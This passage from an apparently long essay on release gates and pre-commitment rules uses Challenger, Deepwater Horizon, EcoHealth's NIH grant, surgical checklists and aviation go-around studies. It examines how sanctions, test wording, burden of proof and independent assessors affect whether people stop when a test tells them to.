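| Lost reputation rises from 30 to 65 | 100 | 105 | Stop |
| Weight of authority rises from 0 to 35 | 100 | 105 | Stop |
| Gain falls from 100 to 60 | 60 | 70 | Stop |

The formula treats the loss of reputation as certain. If the optimist loses reputation only when somebody notices, the expected loss falls from 70 to 55.

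People who disagree about the danger can all have reason to keep to a checklist if they would lose enough by breaking it. In the launch example, the optimist who put the chance of disaster at 0.1% expected to gain 9 by going, and someone who saw no danger at all would expect the full benefit of 10. Nobody who values the launch as they do can expect to gain more than that. If they would reliably lose more than 10 by breaking the checklist, all of them will keep to it. Someone who thinks the launch is worth 50, or who expects to get away with breaking the checklist, won't.

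People may keep to a checklist they think is wrong if they would be punished for any breach, even one that turned out well. Schauer thought this would work but be hard to carry out, because people dislike punishing someone whose decision turned out well. American courts manage it when they exclude illegally obtained evidence, even where seizing it was for the best. As an alternative, he suggested punishing only the breaches that turn out to be mistakes, but very severely. He expected this to make people cautious, partly because they could not be sure officials would agree with them about what counted as a mistake.

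Alexander worried that too many people would go ahead in the false belief that they were justified. The launch figures support his worry. If officials penalize a breach only when disaster follows, the optimist expects to be penalized one time in a thousand. The penalty would have to exceed 9,000, nine times the loss from the disaster, to outweigh a gain of 9. The pessimist, who puts the danger at 5%, needs no penalty. Penalizing only disasters does least to deter the people the gate is supposed to stop. It also would not have penalized any of the Shuttle flights that landed safely under Mulloy's waivers.

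Giving someone else control of the launch takes the decision away from the optimist. If a launch physically requires a code that only an outside inspector has, it makes no difference whether the optimist values going at 100 or 10,000. *Second-Order Decisions* describes delegation to a trusted associate or an authority as the most obvious way to export a decision. But the inspector now has to decide, and may be frightened, friendly with the management or wrong. And unlike Ulysses, who could not dismiss his crew while he was tied to the mast, the optimist may be able to regain control by replacing the inspector with a more agreeable one. If doing so lowers the value of overriding from 100 to 80 and the other numbers stay the same, that value still exceeds the expected loss of 70, and the launch goes ahead.

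### Obedience without a policeman

The weight of authority is the hardest of these numbers to measure. The best-known evidence that it matters comes from psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In 1984, Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and 804 of them again about a year later. They asked how often people broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting. They also asked whether people expected to be caught, whether they thought the offences wrong, and whether they felt obliged to obey the law and supported the police and courts.

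Tyler found that people who saw the authorities as legitimate reported obeying more, even after he allowed for their fear of punishment and their other views. Their sense of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities had treated them fairly, and less on whether they had got the result they wanted. This offers some hope that opponents will accept a gate whose results they dislike if it gives them a fair hearing.

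The study has large limits as evidence about gates, however. People reported their own behaviour, and may have made it sound better than it was. The second round of interviews helps to show whether respect came before obedience, but it can't rule out that some other trait causes both. Most of the offences were petty and offered little gain, so the results don't show whether a sense of legitimacy would ever outweigh a gain of 100. The strongest influence Tyler found was whether people thought the offence morally wrong. An optimist who believes that stopping is the mistake lacks that motive, and has only respect for the authority as a reason to stop.

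Organisations may also differ from motorists. Borry et al. (2018), in *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following*, link obedience at work to features of the rules themselves, which supports writing a gate down and applying it the same way each time. But Sherwin (1999), in *Legal Rules and Social Reform*, argued that legal systems depend on a habit of obedience, because sanctions are never fully effective, and that the habit can break when rules depart too far from what people already believe. For someone who thinks a gate absurd, the weight of authority may therefore be smallest when it is most needed. It can even be negative, if people break a rule to show that its makers had no right to impose it. If the weight is −20, the optimist's expected cost falls from 70 to 50, and the sanction would have to rise from 80 to more than 180 to prevent the override.

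## Can a test be written so that people with different beliefs read its result the same way?

Sanctions don't deter an optimist who can plausibly say that the trigger never occurred. Reputation and respect for the rule don't help much either unless people agree about what the test showed, and people who disagree about the danger often disagree about the result too. The wording of a test can increase or reduce their room to disagree about its result.

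### A number or an adjective

"Drive no faster than 60 mph" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. Someone has to work out what speed is safe in either case. A rule usually takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to apply, because drivers have to predict what a judge will consider reasonable and the judge then has to decide.

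If a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, and a standard costs 10 to write and 7 to apply, the rule becomes cheaper after 15 decisions. A company that releases three major products a year would take five years to reach that point, which makes a standard like "adequate safeguards" appealing. But if each decision under the standard also starts an argument that costs 30, the rule is cheaper from the third decision onwards.

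Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A launch controller needs only a second to compare a leak reading with a 16% limit, but would need a meeting to decide whether a leak was "acceptable". Kaplow treated how detailed a law should be as a separate question. NASA's wind limits are complicated because they vary with height above the ground, but NASA still sets them before launch day. Adding more numbers may therefore be enough to answer people who object that a single number is crude.

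A number chosen early can be wrong because the people who choose it don't know what the judge of a later case will know. A standard lets that judge use everything people have learned since, but it also lets a company argue that further precautions would cost too much when only the company knows the cost.

### A pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, were closing up a new oil well so that another rig could finish it later. BP was in charge of the well, while Transocean owned the rig and employed its drilling crew. Cement at the bottom of the well had to keep the oil and gas out, and only one of the crew's tests, the negative pressure test, could check it. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside and waits. The cement is holding if the pressure stays at zero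 and nothing flows, but if the pressure climbs, something is leaking in.

The crew let the pressure out of the drill pipe three times, and each time it climbed back, to 1,262 pounds per square inch (psi), then 773, then 1,400. On the second attempt, about 15 barrels of fluid came out of the well. A simple calculation, which nobody had done, would have predicted three to five. According to the BP men who survived, Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor, attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal pressed on it and raised the pressure below. He told them this happened all the time. Anderson died that night, and Transocean has challenged these accounts. Experts who spoke to the official investigators agreed that no such effect exists.

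Don Vidrine, one of BP's two supervisors on the rig, had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, another pipe into the same well, because BP's permit named that pipe and probably also because the drill pipe reading worried him. The two pipes should have shown the same pressure, but the kill line stayed at zero for 30 minutes while the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. Vidrine kept talking about the 1,400 for so long that the crew found it funny. Everyone apparently accepted the zero reading in the end, and they carried on with the work. The well blew out that night, killing eleven men.

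These men's own lives were at risk, so it is hard to believe that they wanted the wrong answer. But they had no agreed criterion for passing the test. For this step, the final written procedure contained only the words "conduct negative test." Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard method, and the regulator did not require the test. Bob Kaluza, BP's other supervisor, later admitted, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails."

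The procedure could have required zero pressure on every open pipe for 30 minutes and, if the test failed, required the crew to stop and call the engineers on shore. The crew might still have believed in the bladder effect, but to continue, someone would have had to take responsibility for waiving a failed test. On the night, they only had to convince themselves that the test had passed.

### Further apart on the same evidence

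The crew seem to have started out believing the cement was good, then looked for an explanation of the readings that fit that belief. Even people who reason perfectly can do something similar if they disagree about what a reading means.

An optimist and a pessimist watch the same alarm on a machine that is either safe or dangerous. The optimist puts the chance of danger at one-third, and the pessimist puts it at two-thirds. If both think the alarm is three times as likely to sound when the machine is dangerous as when it is safe, each alarm triples their odds of danger. The optimist starts at odds of 1 to 2, and one alarm raises them to 3 to 2, or 60%. But if the optimist thinks the alarm is just as likely to sound when the machine is safe, hearing it doesn't change the optimist's odds.

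| Alarms heard | Pessimist who trusts the alarm | Optimist who trusts the alarm | Optimist who thinks it is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 86% | 60% | 33% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 33% |

After the alarm sounds five times, the two people's estimates are within a percentage point of each other if both trust it, but the gap between their estimates doubles if only the pessimist does.

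More evidence may not resolve a disagreement about a test, though the usual answer is that a long enough record will show whether the test is any good. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that two people may still disagree after seeing every result and updating their beliefs correctly, even if they have only the slightest doubt about the test.

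This is roughly their example, with numbers added. The optimist is almost sure that a dangerous machine would set off the alarm in 70% of runs and a safe one in 30%, give or take half a percentage point. The pessimist is almost sure that the figures are 72% and 28%. Each also allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the alarm has nothing to do with danger, and in that case considers every rate equally likely.

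After a very large number of runs, the alarm rate settles at 72%. The pessimist expected this rate from a dangerous machine and becomes practically certain of danger. The optimist expected 70% or 30%, and after so many runs cannot attribute the difference to chance. The optimist therefore concludes that the alarm is meaningless and returns to the starting belief of one-third. Had the rate settled at 70%, the optimist would have become certain of danger, while the pessimist would have dismissed the alarm and stayed at two-thirds. With these starting beliefs, the two end up at least about a third apart whatever the rate is. Before the first run, each would also have been very confident that they would learn the truth and the other would not.

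Small doubts don't always cause lasting disagreement. Whether they do depends on how much probability people give to results far from the ones they expect. In one family of cases that Acemoglu and colleagues analysed, agreement survives if those probabilities fall quickly as results get further from what people expect, as in a normal distribution, but can fail if they fall slowly. They also found that people's beliefs can come close together and stay close for a long time before diverging again. This is somewhat reassuring, because real gates rely on a limited number of test results.

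They also describe a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof of one, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty measurements. Similarly, an alarm that sounds constantly may be less convincing to an optimist than one that sounds twice, because the optimist may conclude that the alarm is faulty.

The optimist and the pessimist agree about the alarm rate itself. If the rule is to stop when the alarm sounds in more than 60% of runs, both can see that a rate of 72% requires them to stop. If the rule were to stop when the machine is dangerous, they would keep disagreeing about whether it applied. The optimist may think the 60% rule is foolish and want to break it, but can't honestly claim that it doesn't apply.

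### Who has to prove what

NASA had no such number for cold booster joints. The day before Challenger's launch, managers called off an attempt because of high crosswinds. The discussion of the cold that evening went wrong from the first telephone call. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of NASA's Shuttle project office, heard the Thiokol engineers recommend a delay. The office's manager, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had heard them raise "some questions and issues". He decided not to take the matter to the next level of the launch chain.

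When Thiokol put its 53°F limit in writing a few hours later, nobody could mistake it for a question, but the engineers then had to prove that launching was dangerous. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that they could never have proved it, since five of the joints held even on Challenger. Brian Russell, a former Thiokol programme manager, recalled 40 years later in a report carried by The Public's Radio that the engineers had actually been saying that the cold increased the risk significantly.

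The burden of proof mattered so much because 24 safe flights were too few to prove anything, so whichever side had to supply the proof would lose the argument. If the true risk had been 12% a flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. To rule out a 1% risk with the same confidence, NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights in a row. These figures treat all flights as alike, although the cold one was different.

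If applicants are strictly required to prove safety, any new machine can be grounded, because the evidence can come only from flying it. Mulloy complained that under Thiokol's limit NASA might not be able to launch until April. Boisjoly was comfortable flying in conditions for which Thiokol had data, even though he knew about the damage to the seals, but he objected to leaving those conditions. A more workable gate might follow his approach, letting people continue within the range they have tested and requiring anyone who wants to go outside it to prove that doing so is safe.

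### A limit of one log

EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses, did have a numerical threshold in its grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Some of the money went to a laboratory in Wuhan, China. If a modified virus grew more than one log (ten times) better than its parent, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it immediately and inform the NIH institute that funded the grant. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, quoted the clause from a federal audit, and the quotation includes a further trigger for a virus that grew more efficiently in human airway cells.

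The audit came from the HHS Office of Inspector General (2023), the watchdog for the US health department. By then NIH had concluded from EcoHealth's progress report for the fifth year of the grant that the research was of a type that EcoHealth should have reported immediately. EcoHealth disagreed and, in a statement quoted by Fox News, disputed the finding that an experiment had shown "enhanced virus growth". The inspector general's office wrote that it had not assessed the scientific results or decided whose interpretation was accurate.

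People could disagree about whether a virus's growth has increased tenfold because scientists can measure it in cultured cells or in live animals, on the second day or the eighth, and by counting infectious particles or copies of its genes. A virus might be far ahead of its parent strain early in an infection and level with it by the end. If a clause doesn't say which measurement counts, the parties have a written rule that still takes judgment to apply, and they will find this out only when one measurement meets the threshold and another doesn't.

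They also argued about dates. EcoHealth started its fifth-year report on NIH's website in July 2019, but the auditors found no evidence that it had fully uploaded the report then. NIH did not follow up until nearly two years after the report was due, according to Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023). The clause relied on EcoHealth to alert NIH about its own experiment, and for a long time nobody checked whether it had.

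Another gate might have caught the project earlier. The government had restricted gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, and in 2017 it began to allow some of this work if a special committee in the health department approved. But the committee reviewed only what the funder referred to it, and in 2018 NIH decided that EcoHealth's work did not need approval. NIH may have been right, and the inspector general said it lacked the expertise to tell whether it was. But it did say, in a passage quoted by the Daily Wire, that staff should "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding what to refer. This would have given NIH a default for doubtful cases. A funder that has already chosen a project and wants the results is badly placed to set that default itself.

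### Rivals who wrote the test together

Opponents might accept a result if they had designed the test themselves. Neuroscientists tried this with two theories of consciousness. According to Nautilus, Stanislas Dehaene advocates global neuronal workspace theory, which associates consciousness with the broadcast of information through large parts of the brain. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that areas towards the back of the cortex are enough for consciousness. Dehaene and Tononi both helped develop the predictions for the Cogitate Consortium's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), a study of 256 people. The consortium and the theorists registered in advance the design, the conflicting predictions and how they would interpret the outcomes.

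This went much further than anyone did on the Deepwater Horizon, and it produced some candour. Supporters of integrated information theory wrote that the results supported two of their registered predictions but not a third, and that the results corroborated the theory's overall claim. An opponent could just as easily call the third prediction central to the theory and treat its failure as refuting it. PsyPost describes the debate between supporters of different theories as sometimes acrimonious, with a particularly low point in 2023.

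Fixing each prediction beforehand doesn't settle how much one failure counts against two successes. Scientists can leave this open, since they have no launch to approve and can run another experiment. The people who write a release gate have to say whether one failure out of three should stop the launch.

The study also supported the outcome of a bet. Nautilus reports that a neuroscientist conceded to a philosopher in a wager about finding the seat of consciousness in the brain. A bet on a discovery is easier to settle than a contest between theories because the person who bet on the discovery loses if nobody has made it by the agreed date, even if the results are unclear.

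### What to write down, and what it costs

The authors of a gate can settle six things in advance that would have helped in these cases, though each has a cost.

| Settled in advance | What happened without it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable trigger, with the method of measurement | EcoHealth and NIH disputed whether a virus had shown enhanced growth | People may work on the measure and neglect the danger |
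| A pass criterion, including how to combine several results | The rig's crew accepted one good reading and explained away a bad one | Some safe cases will fail |
| The burden of proof | Thiokol's engineers had to show that the joint would fail | Requiring proof of safety can ground anything new |
| A default for unclear results | The crew carried on with two pipes that contradicted each other | Whoever gains from the default has a reason to keep results unclear |
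| An assessor who is not the applicant | EcoHealth had to report on its own experiments | Outsiders are slower and may know less |
| A recorded reason for any waiver | BP changed its plans for closing the well by email and conversation | Paperwork, which can become routine |

It is easy to underestimate the harm false alarms do. Imagine 1,000 launches, of which 10 would end in disaster, and a test that catches 9 of those 10 but also stops 5% of the safe launches, or about 50. Roughly five in six stops are then mistakes. With the values from the launch example (a benefit of 10 and a loss of 1,000), the test is still well worth using, because it prevents losses of 9,000 and gives up benefits of about 590. But people who see five false alarms for every real one will learn to dismiss alarms as routine.

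Whether an optimist believes a "stop" can also depend on how often they think the test gives false alarms. The optimist in the launch example put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and would go ahead at anything below 1%. If this optimist accepts that the test stops only 5% of safe launches, a "stop" raises their estimate to about 1.8%, and they no longer want to launch. If they think the test stops 20% of safe launches, their estimate rises only to about 0.45%, and they dismiss the "stop" as a false alarm. A "stop" changes this optimist's decision only if they think the false-alarm rate is below about 9%. People who cannot agree about the danger may therefore do better to measure the test's error rate together, on cases where they already know the answer, before using it for a real decision.

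People can also satisfy a measure without reducing the danger, as NASA did when it redefined the failure of a turbine blade. An easier way is to repeat the test. If a leaking well has a one-in-five chance of passing any single test, it has almost an even chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The crew in the Gulf probably didn't intend to cheat, but they counted a pass and disregarded the earlier failures. A pass criterion needs a rule about repeats, such as requiring people to find and fix the cause of a failure before they test again.

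The default for an unclear result matters partly because it affects how carefully people test. BP had pumped an unusual mixture of leftover fluids between the drilling mud and the seawater to avoid disposing of them as hazardous waste. Some of the mixture leaked to where it could confuse the readings, and it may have blocked the kill line and produced the reassuring zero. The crew could have flushed it out and started again, but that would have taken time. People gain nothing by taking that time if an unclear result lets them carry on, whereas a rule that stops them gives them a good reason to test properly. However, an opponent of the project may then gain by raising doubts about every result.

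An independent assessor would not have needed to be far away. By industry practice, BP's supervisors on the rig had the final word on the test, but they had spent hours discussing it with the crew and had come to share the crew's theory. BP had engineers on shore who knew more and had taken no part in that discussion, but it did not require the supervisors to get their approval. About an hour after the test, one of these engineers telephoned from Houston with the well's data on his screen. Vidrine told him that there had been problems with the test but that they had been resolved. Vidrine did not ask for a decision, and the engineer seems not to have made one. Distance has drawbacks too, as when NIH went nearly two years without following up on an overdue report.

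A recorded reason won't stop a determined manager from granting a waiver, but it gives other people something to challenge, provided they see it. Mulloy's waivers were on file but never reached the officials who might have objected. The record also has to contain a reason. BP changed its procedure for closing the well at least four times in the last nine days without formally assessing the risks. A colleague replied "Seems ok to me" when one engineer asked by email whether anyone had issues with placing a cement plug unusually deep in the well.

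## Do people stop when a test set in advance tells them to?

A well-written test does little good if people ignore it. Researchers have counted how often people ignore such tests in operating theatres, cockpits, companies and laboratories, and the rates range from almost never to most of the time. The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery, where they serve mostly as reminders. There is less evidence on whether a test will stop someone who wants to go ahead, and it is less encouraging.

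### Nineteen items in the operating theatre

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, tried a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Surgical teams paused before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. They confirmed aloud, among other things, the patient's identity, any allergies, whether the patient had received antibiotics and whether all the sponges had been removed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, or from roughly 56 deaths to 32. The major complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

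A surgical checklist works almost entirely by helping the team remember and communicate, since no surgeon wants to leave a sponge inside a patient. It can delay an impatient surgeon, for instance when nobody has given the antibiotic yet, but the surgeon will rarely dispute that the patient should have it.

The checklist seems to have worked as a good reminder to give antibiotics correctly. Across the eight hospitals, correct use rose from 56% to 83%, partly because three of them began giving the antibiotics in the operating theatre instead of on the ward. At one hospital in a poorer country, correct use rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The results at another hospital, in a rich country, are harder to explain. Complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after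 the checklist was introduced. The new team briefings may have helped, staff may have taken more care because they were in a study, or the drop may have been due to chance.

Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the room. This is only partial evidence that being watched didn't cause the improvement, because the teams knew about the study either way. The study also had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before. In the four richer hospitals, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

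Ontario tested the checklist on a much larger scale when the province required its hospitals to report publicly on whether they used one. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The plausible range for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, so the checklist may have prevented some deaths, but it almost certainly didn't halve them.

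Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied medical errors, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario results that the teams had probably not actually used the checklist. Another explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less to gain. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a Chilean hospital where the odds of dying fell by almost 30%, suggests that the checklist may expose hospitals that have not yet reached a high standard of care. The antibiotic figures and Ontario's low death rate at the start fit this explanation. The pilot hospitals also had much more help. Each had a local investigator to lead the project, support from management, training, and a report on its own weaknesses before it began. The pilot therefore tested the checklist together with this support, while many Ontario hospitals may have had little more than a form and a deadline.

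*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvement in complications after surgery. One American study in the review, of 6,935 operations, recorded no fall in deaths (0.9% before the checklist, 1.0% after). Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections after most other kinds of surgery hardly changed or seemed to rise. When researchers compare that many outcomes, one or two will often show a large improvement by chance.

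A later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, includes a stronger study from Scotland, using the records of more than five million patients. Surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms around the time hospitals adopted the checklist, while patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement. This makes it less likely that a general rise in the quality of care explains the fall. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the checklist.

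### Ticked boxes

A video study of surgery makes Leape's suspicion about Ontario more plausible. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, recorded 45 operations in one theatre in Copenhagen, where a nurse ticks off 28 items on a computer screen. The patients' records listed 89% of the items as completed, but the videos showed that the teams had completed 47%.

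The teams carried out the first two pauses in every operation and the last one in 80% (the records showed 93%). But the pause before the first cut, with eight items to confirm, typically lasted about 42 seconds, and on average only 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked an allergy got no credit. The true share of checks performed may therefore be higher than 47%. On the other hand, everyone had agreed to be filmed, which should have encouraged them to do better than usual.

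The same thing happens outside Copenhagen. Hospitals in Colorado reported that the checklist was standard practice, but trained observers who recorded 854 cases at ten of them found that teams often didn't follow it fully (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). Staff interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* admitted that people sometimes marked the checklist complete when it wasn't.

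If half of the items go unspoken even when everybody in the room wants the patient to live, records kept by the people a gate is supposed to restrain deserve even less trust, because those people have a reason to tick the box without doing the check. A study that measures compliance from such records will also overstate it, and will then tend to attribute poor results to the checklist when they happened because people didn't use it.

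### The check that nobody minded

Pilots invented this sort of checklist, and they skip items too. On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with its gust lock on. The lock holds the control surfaces still to protect them from wind while the aircraft is parked, and a pilot can't fly with it engaged. The jet ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and all seven people on board died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015).

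Before every take-off, pilots are supposed to move the controls through their full range to check that they are free. The two pilots at Bedford had not done so. According to the NTSB, flight recorder data suggested that they had also not completed the check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. The board treated the omission as a habit.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the checks the pilots made, two complete and 16 partial. They made a check before seven of the first ten take-offs on the recorder, 12 of the first 47, and six of the next 129. The last complete check came before take-off number 14. The pilots seem to have gradually lost the habit during a long run of flights on which skipping the check did no harm.

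This was a failure of memory and routine, since the check takes seconds and no pilot wants to take off with locked controls. After the accident, the National Business Aviation Association examined how common the problem was in *Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016). Crews made an incomplete check or none at all on nearly 18% of 144,000 flights, according to Flying's *NBAA Reports on Bizav Flight Crew Non-Compliance*. The Bedford crew were far worse than average, but compliance was only about 82% even for an easy check that everyone agrees with.

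Gulfstream had also built in a mechanical interlock that did not depend on anyone's memory. It was supposed to stop the pilots from moving the throttle levers more than 6° while the gust lock was on, which would have left too little power for take-off. When investigators tested other G-IVs after the crash, they could move the levers three to four times that far. Physical gates are a good way to guard against forgetfulness, but they still have to be tested.

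### Ninety-seven landings in a hundred

Another airline rule demands much more of pilots. An airliner coming in to land has to be stable by a set height, commonly 1,000 or 500 feet above the ground. This means it is on the right path, at the right speed, descending at a reasonable rate and with its wheels and flaps in position. If it isn't, the crew must go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. Pilots can tell whether the aircraft is stable mostly by reading their instruments. Following the rule takes restraint, because going around uses fuel and takes time, and the pilots have a runway in front of them that they think they can land on.

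Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around when the approach is unstable, but they mostly don't. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, put compliance at about 3%. About 4% of approaches are unstable, so of every 1,000 approaches, about 40 should end in a go-around and about one does.

To find out why, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots from around the world and asked each to recall a recent unstable approach in detail. Some pilots had gone around on one unstable approach and landed from another within the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe one kind of event or the other, so that the study would not simply compare cautious people with bold ones. The pilots answered most questions on a scale from 1 to 6.

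| | Recalled going around | Recalled landing anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Agreed with the company's policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for landing from an unstable approach | 50% | 45% |
| Felt afterwards that they had made the right decision | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Pilots who went around and pilots who landed barely differed in their view of the rule or their expectation of a reprimand, but they did differ in how dangerous the approach had seemed to them. They decided whether to land based on how worried they were, which is more or less what they would have done without a rule. Some of the 3% who obeyed probably wanted to go around anyway, so the rule may have restrained even fewer crews than that.

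The random assignment determined only which event a pilot described, so this isn't an experiment on going around. Pilots may also remember an approach as less dangerous than it felt if they landed safely, and as more dangerous if they went around. That would exaggerate the gap in perceived danger, but it would not obviously hide a difference in respect for the rule.

Pilots also told Blajev and Curtis that the criteria were unrealistic. When asked for their own limits, they said an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed or rate of descent as late as 500 feet. Their objection has some merit, because go-arounds are also risky. Pilots report that about one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis concede that the Foundation's existing guidance may lead crews to abandon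 approaches that carry very little risk. Most of the landings in the survey went well, and each one that did gave the crew another reason to think the rule too strict. NASA's managers came to accept damaged O-rings in much the same way.

Afterwards, the pilots who had landed leaned, on average, towards agreeing that they should not have made that decision (4.15, against 1.43 for those who went around). Pre-commitment is meant for roughly this situation, in which people hold one view before and after the event and another during the minute or two when they decide. Some of the regret may only be what pilots think they ought to tell a safety survey. Blajev and Curtis also suspected that pilots still have their complaint about the criteria in mind at the next unstable approach, but not their regret.

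Prompting from a colleague seems to matter a good deal. Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled somebody prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13% of those who landed. First officers may speak up mainly on the worst approaches, so the prompt may not have caused the decision. But some pilots who landed said the captain's authority made them feel inhibited about calling for a go-around.

### The managers who had the data

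Airlines could detect almost every landing from an unstable approach, because aircraft record their speed, height and rate of descent. Of the airline managers the project surveyed, 91% worked at companies with a programme for analysing such data. Only 47% of the managers with a programme gave a compliance rate from it, and their average answer was 44%. The few managers who estimated the rate for the whole industry guessed 20% on average, but the true rate was 3%.

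Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft is outside any one of the limits, but airlines told the researchers that they had set their systems to report an approach only when it broke more than one. A US aviation authority definition required more than two. A pilot can therefore break an airline's rule by continuing an approach that its software won't report. These different definitions also make the 3% figure a little uncertain, because it depends on which approaches are counted as unstable.

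Of the managers, 37% disagreed that they debriefed every crew who broke the policy. The managers' survey was much weaker than the pilots', because only 164 of the 880 visitors to its website completed it and only 128 of those replies were usable. The people who answered were probably more interested in the problem than those who didn't, so the true share may be higher.

Blajev and Curtis wanted airlines to set targets for compliance, follow up on every landing from an unstable approach without blaming the pilots, and install automatic alerts where they could. They also proposed letting crews adjust the rule in a controlled way. Suppose an airline requires a go-around if the wheels haven't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Before the descent, the crew might agree to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway, provided that they met the airline's conditions,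 but keep the limit at seven on a short, wet one. The pilots would have a rule that they found sensible, and they would still have set the limit before they were tempted to exceed it.

But relaxing a rule can raise compliance without making anybody safer. If an airline lowers the height at which an aircraft must be stable from 1,000 feet to 500, crews that used to stabilize between those heights now count as compliant, even if they fly exactly as before. Such a reform should be judged by how many dangerous approaches crews abandon, which compliance alone can't show.

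### When a product is failing

Managers also find it hard to drop a failing product, even though they have months and sales figures to help them decide, while a crew on final approach has only a minute or so. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin gave managers a simulated product launch, then showed them evidence that the product was doing badly. Many kept it going, and giving them better information did little to change this. Committing the managers beforehand to a rule for when to stop worked better, as did bringing in a new person to make the decision.

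This is the most direct evidence in favour of release gates, because the managers wanted to continue and the rule made more of them stop. But it comes from a laboratory, where no real money or career depended on the product and nobody could quietly lower the sales target halfway through, as a real company can.

Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several remedies in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). Business students chose which of two beers should get extra marketing money, learned that their choice had done poorly, and then divided more money between the two. Students favoured their first choice less if they had set minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy to follow if the beer missed them. Judging students on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out also reduced this tendency, as did making a bad result less threatening to them personally. The last two remedies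 reduce what a person loses by admitting a mistake, which few release gates try to do.

People may persist with a failing product because they don't like to admit that they launched a dud, or because they believed in it from the start. In *Stuck in the Past* (2006), Eyal Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin found that managers with this early belief could persist even when they had not made the decision to launch. The belief affected how they read the later evidence.

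Some persistence of this kind is reasonable. Suppose a manager is 80% sure that a product will succeed, and poor early sales are three times as likely for a failure as for a success. Poor sales should then lower her odds of success from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, or 57%. If the product is worth continuing only when its chance of success is above 60%, she should stop. But suppose she blames bad weather for some of the poor sales, and so treats them as only one and a half times as likely for a failure as for a success. Her odds then fall only to 4 to 1.5, or 73%, and she continues.

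| | Chance of success before the sales figures | After a fair reading | After explaining some of it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who believed in the product | 80% | 57%, stop | 73%, continue |
| Newcomer with no view | 50% | 25%, stop | 40%, stop |

The newcomer stops even after making the same excuse, which suggests that a replacement can work, but not one who has already absorbed the group's views. A new manager who has sat through a year of enthusiastic meetings about the product is not really a newcomer. On the Deepwater Horizon, a fresh supervisor who had spent the evening with the crew might also have accepted their theory about the pressure readings.

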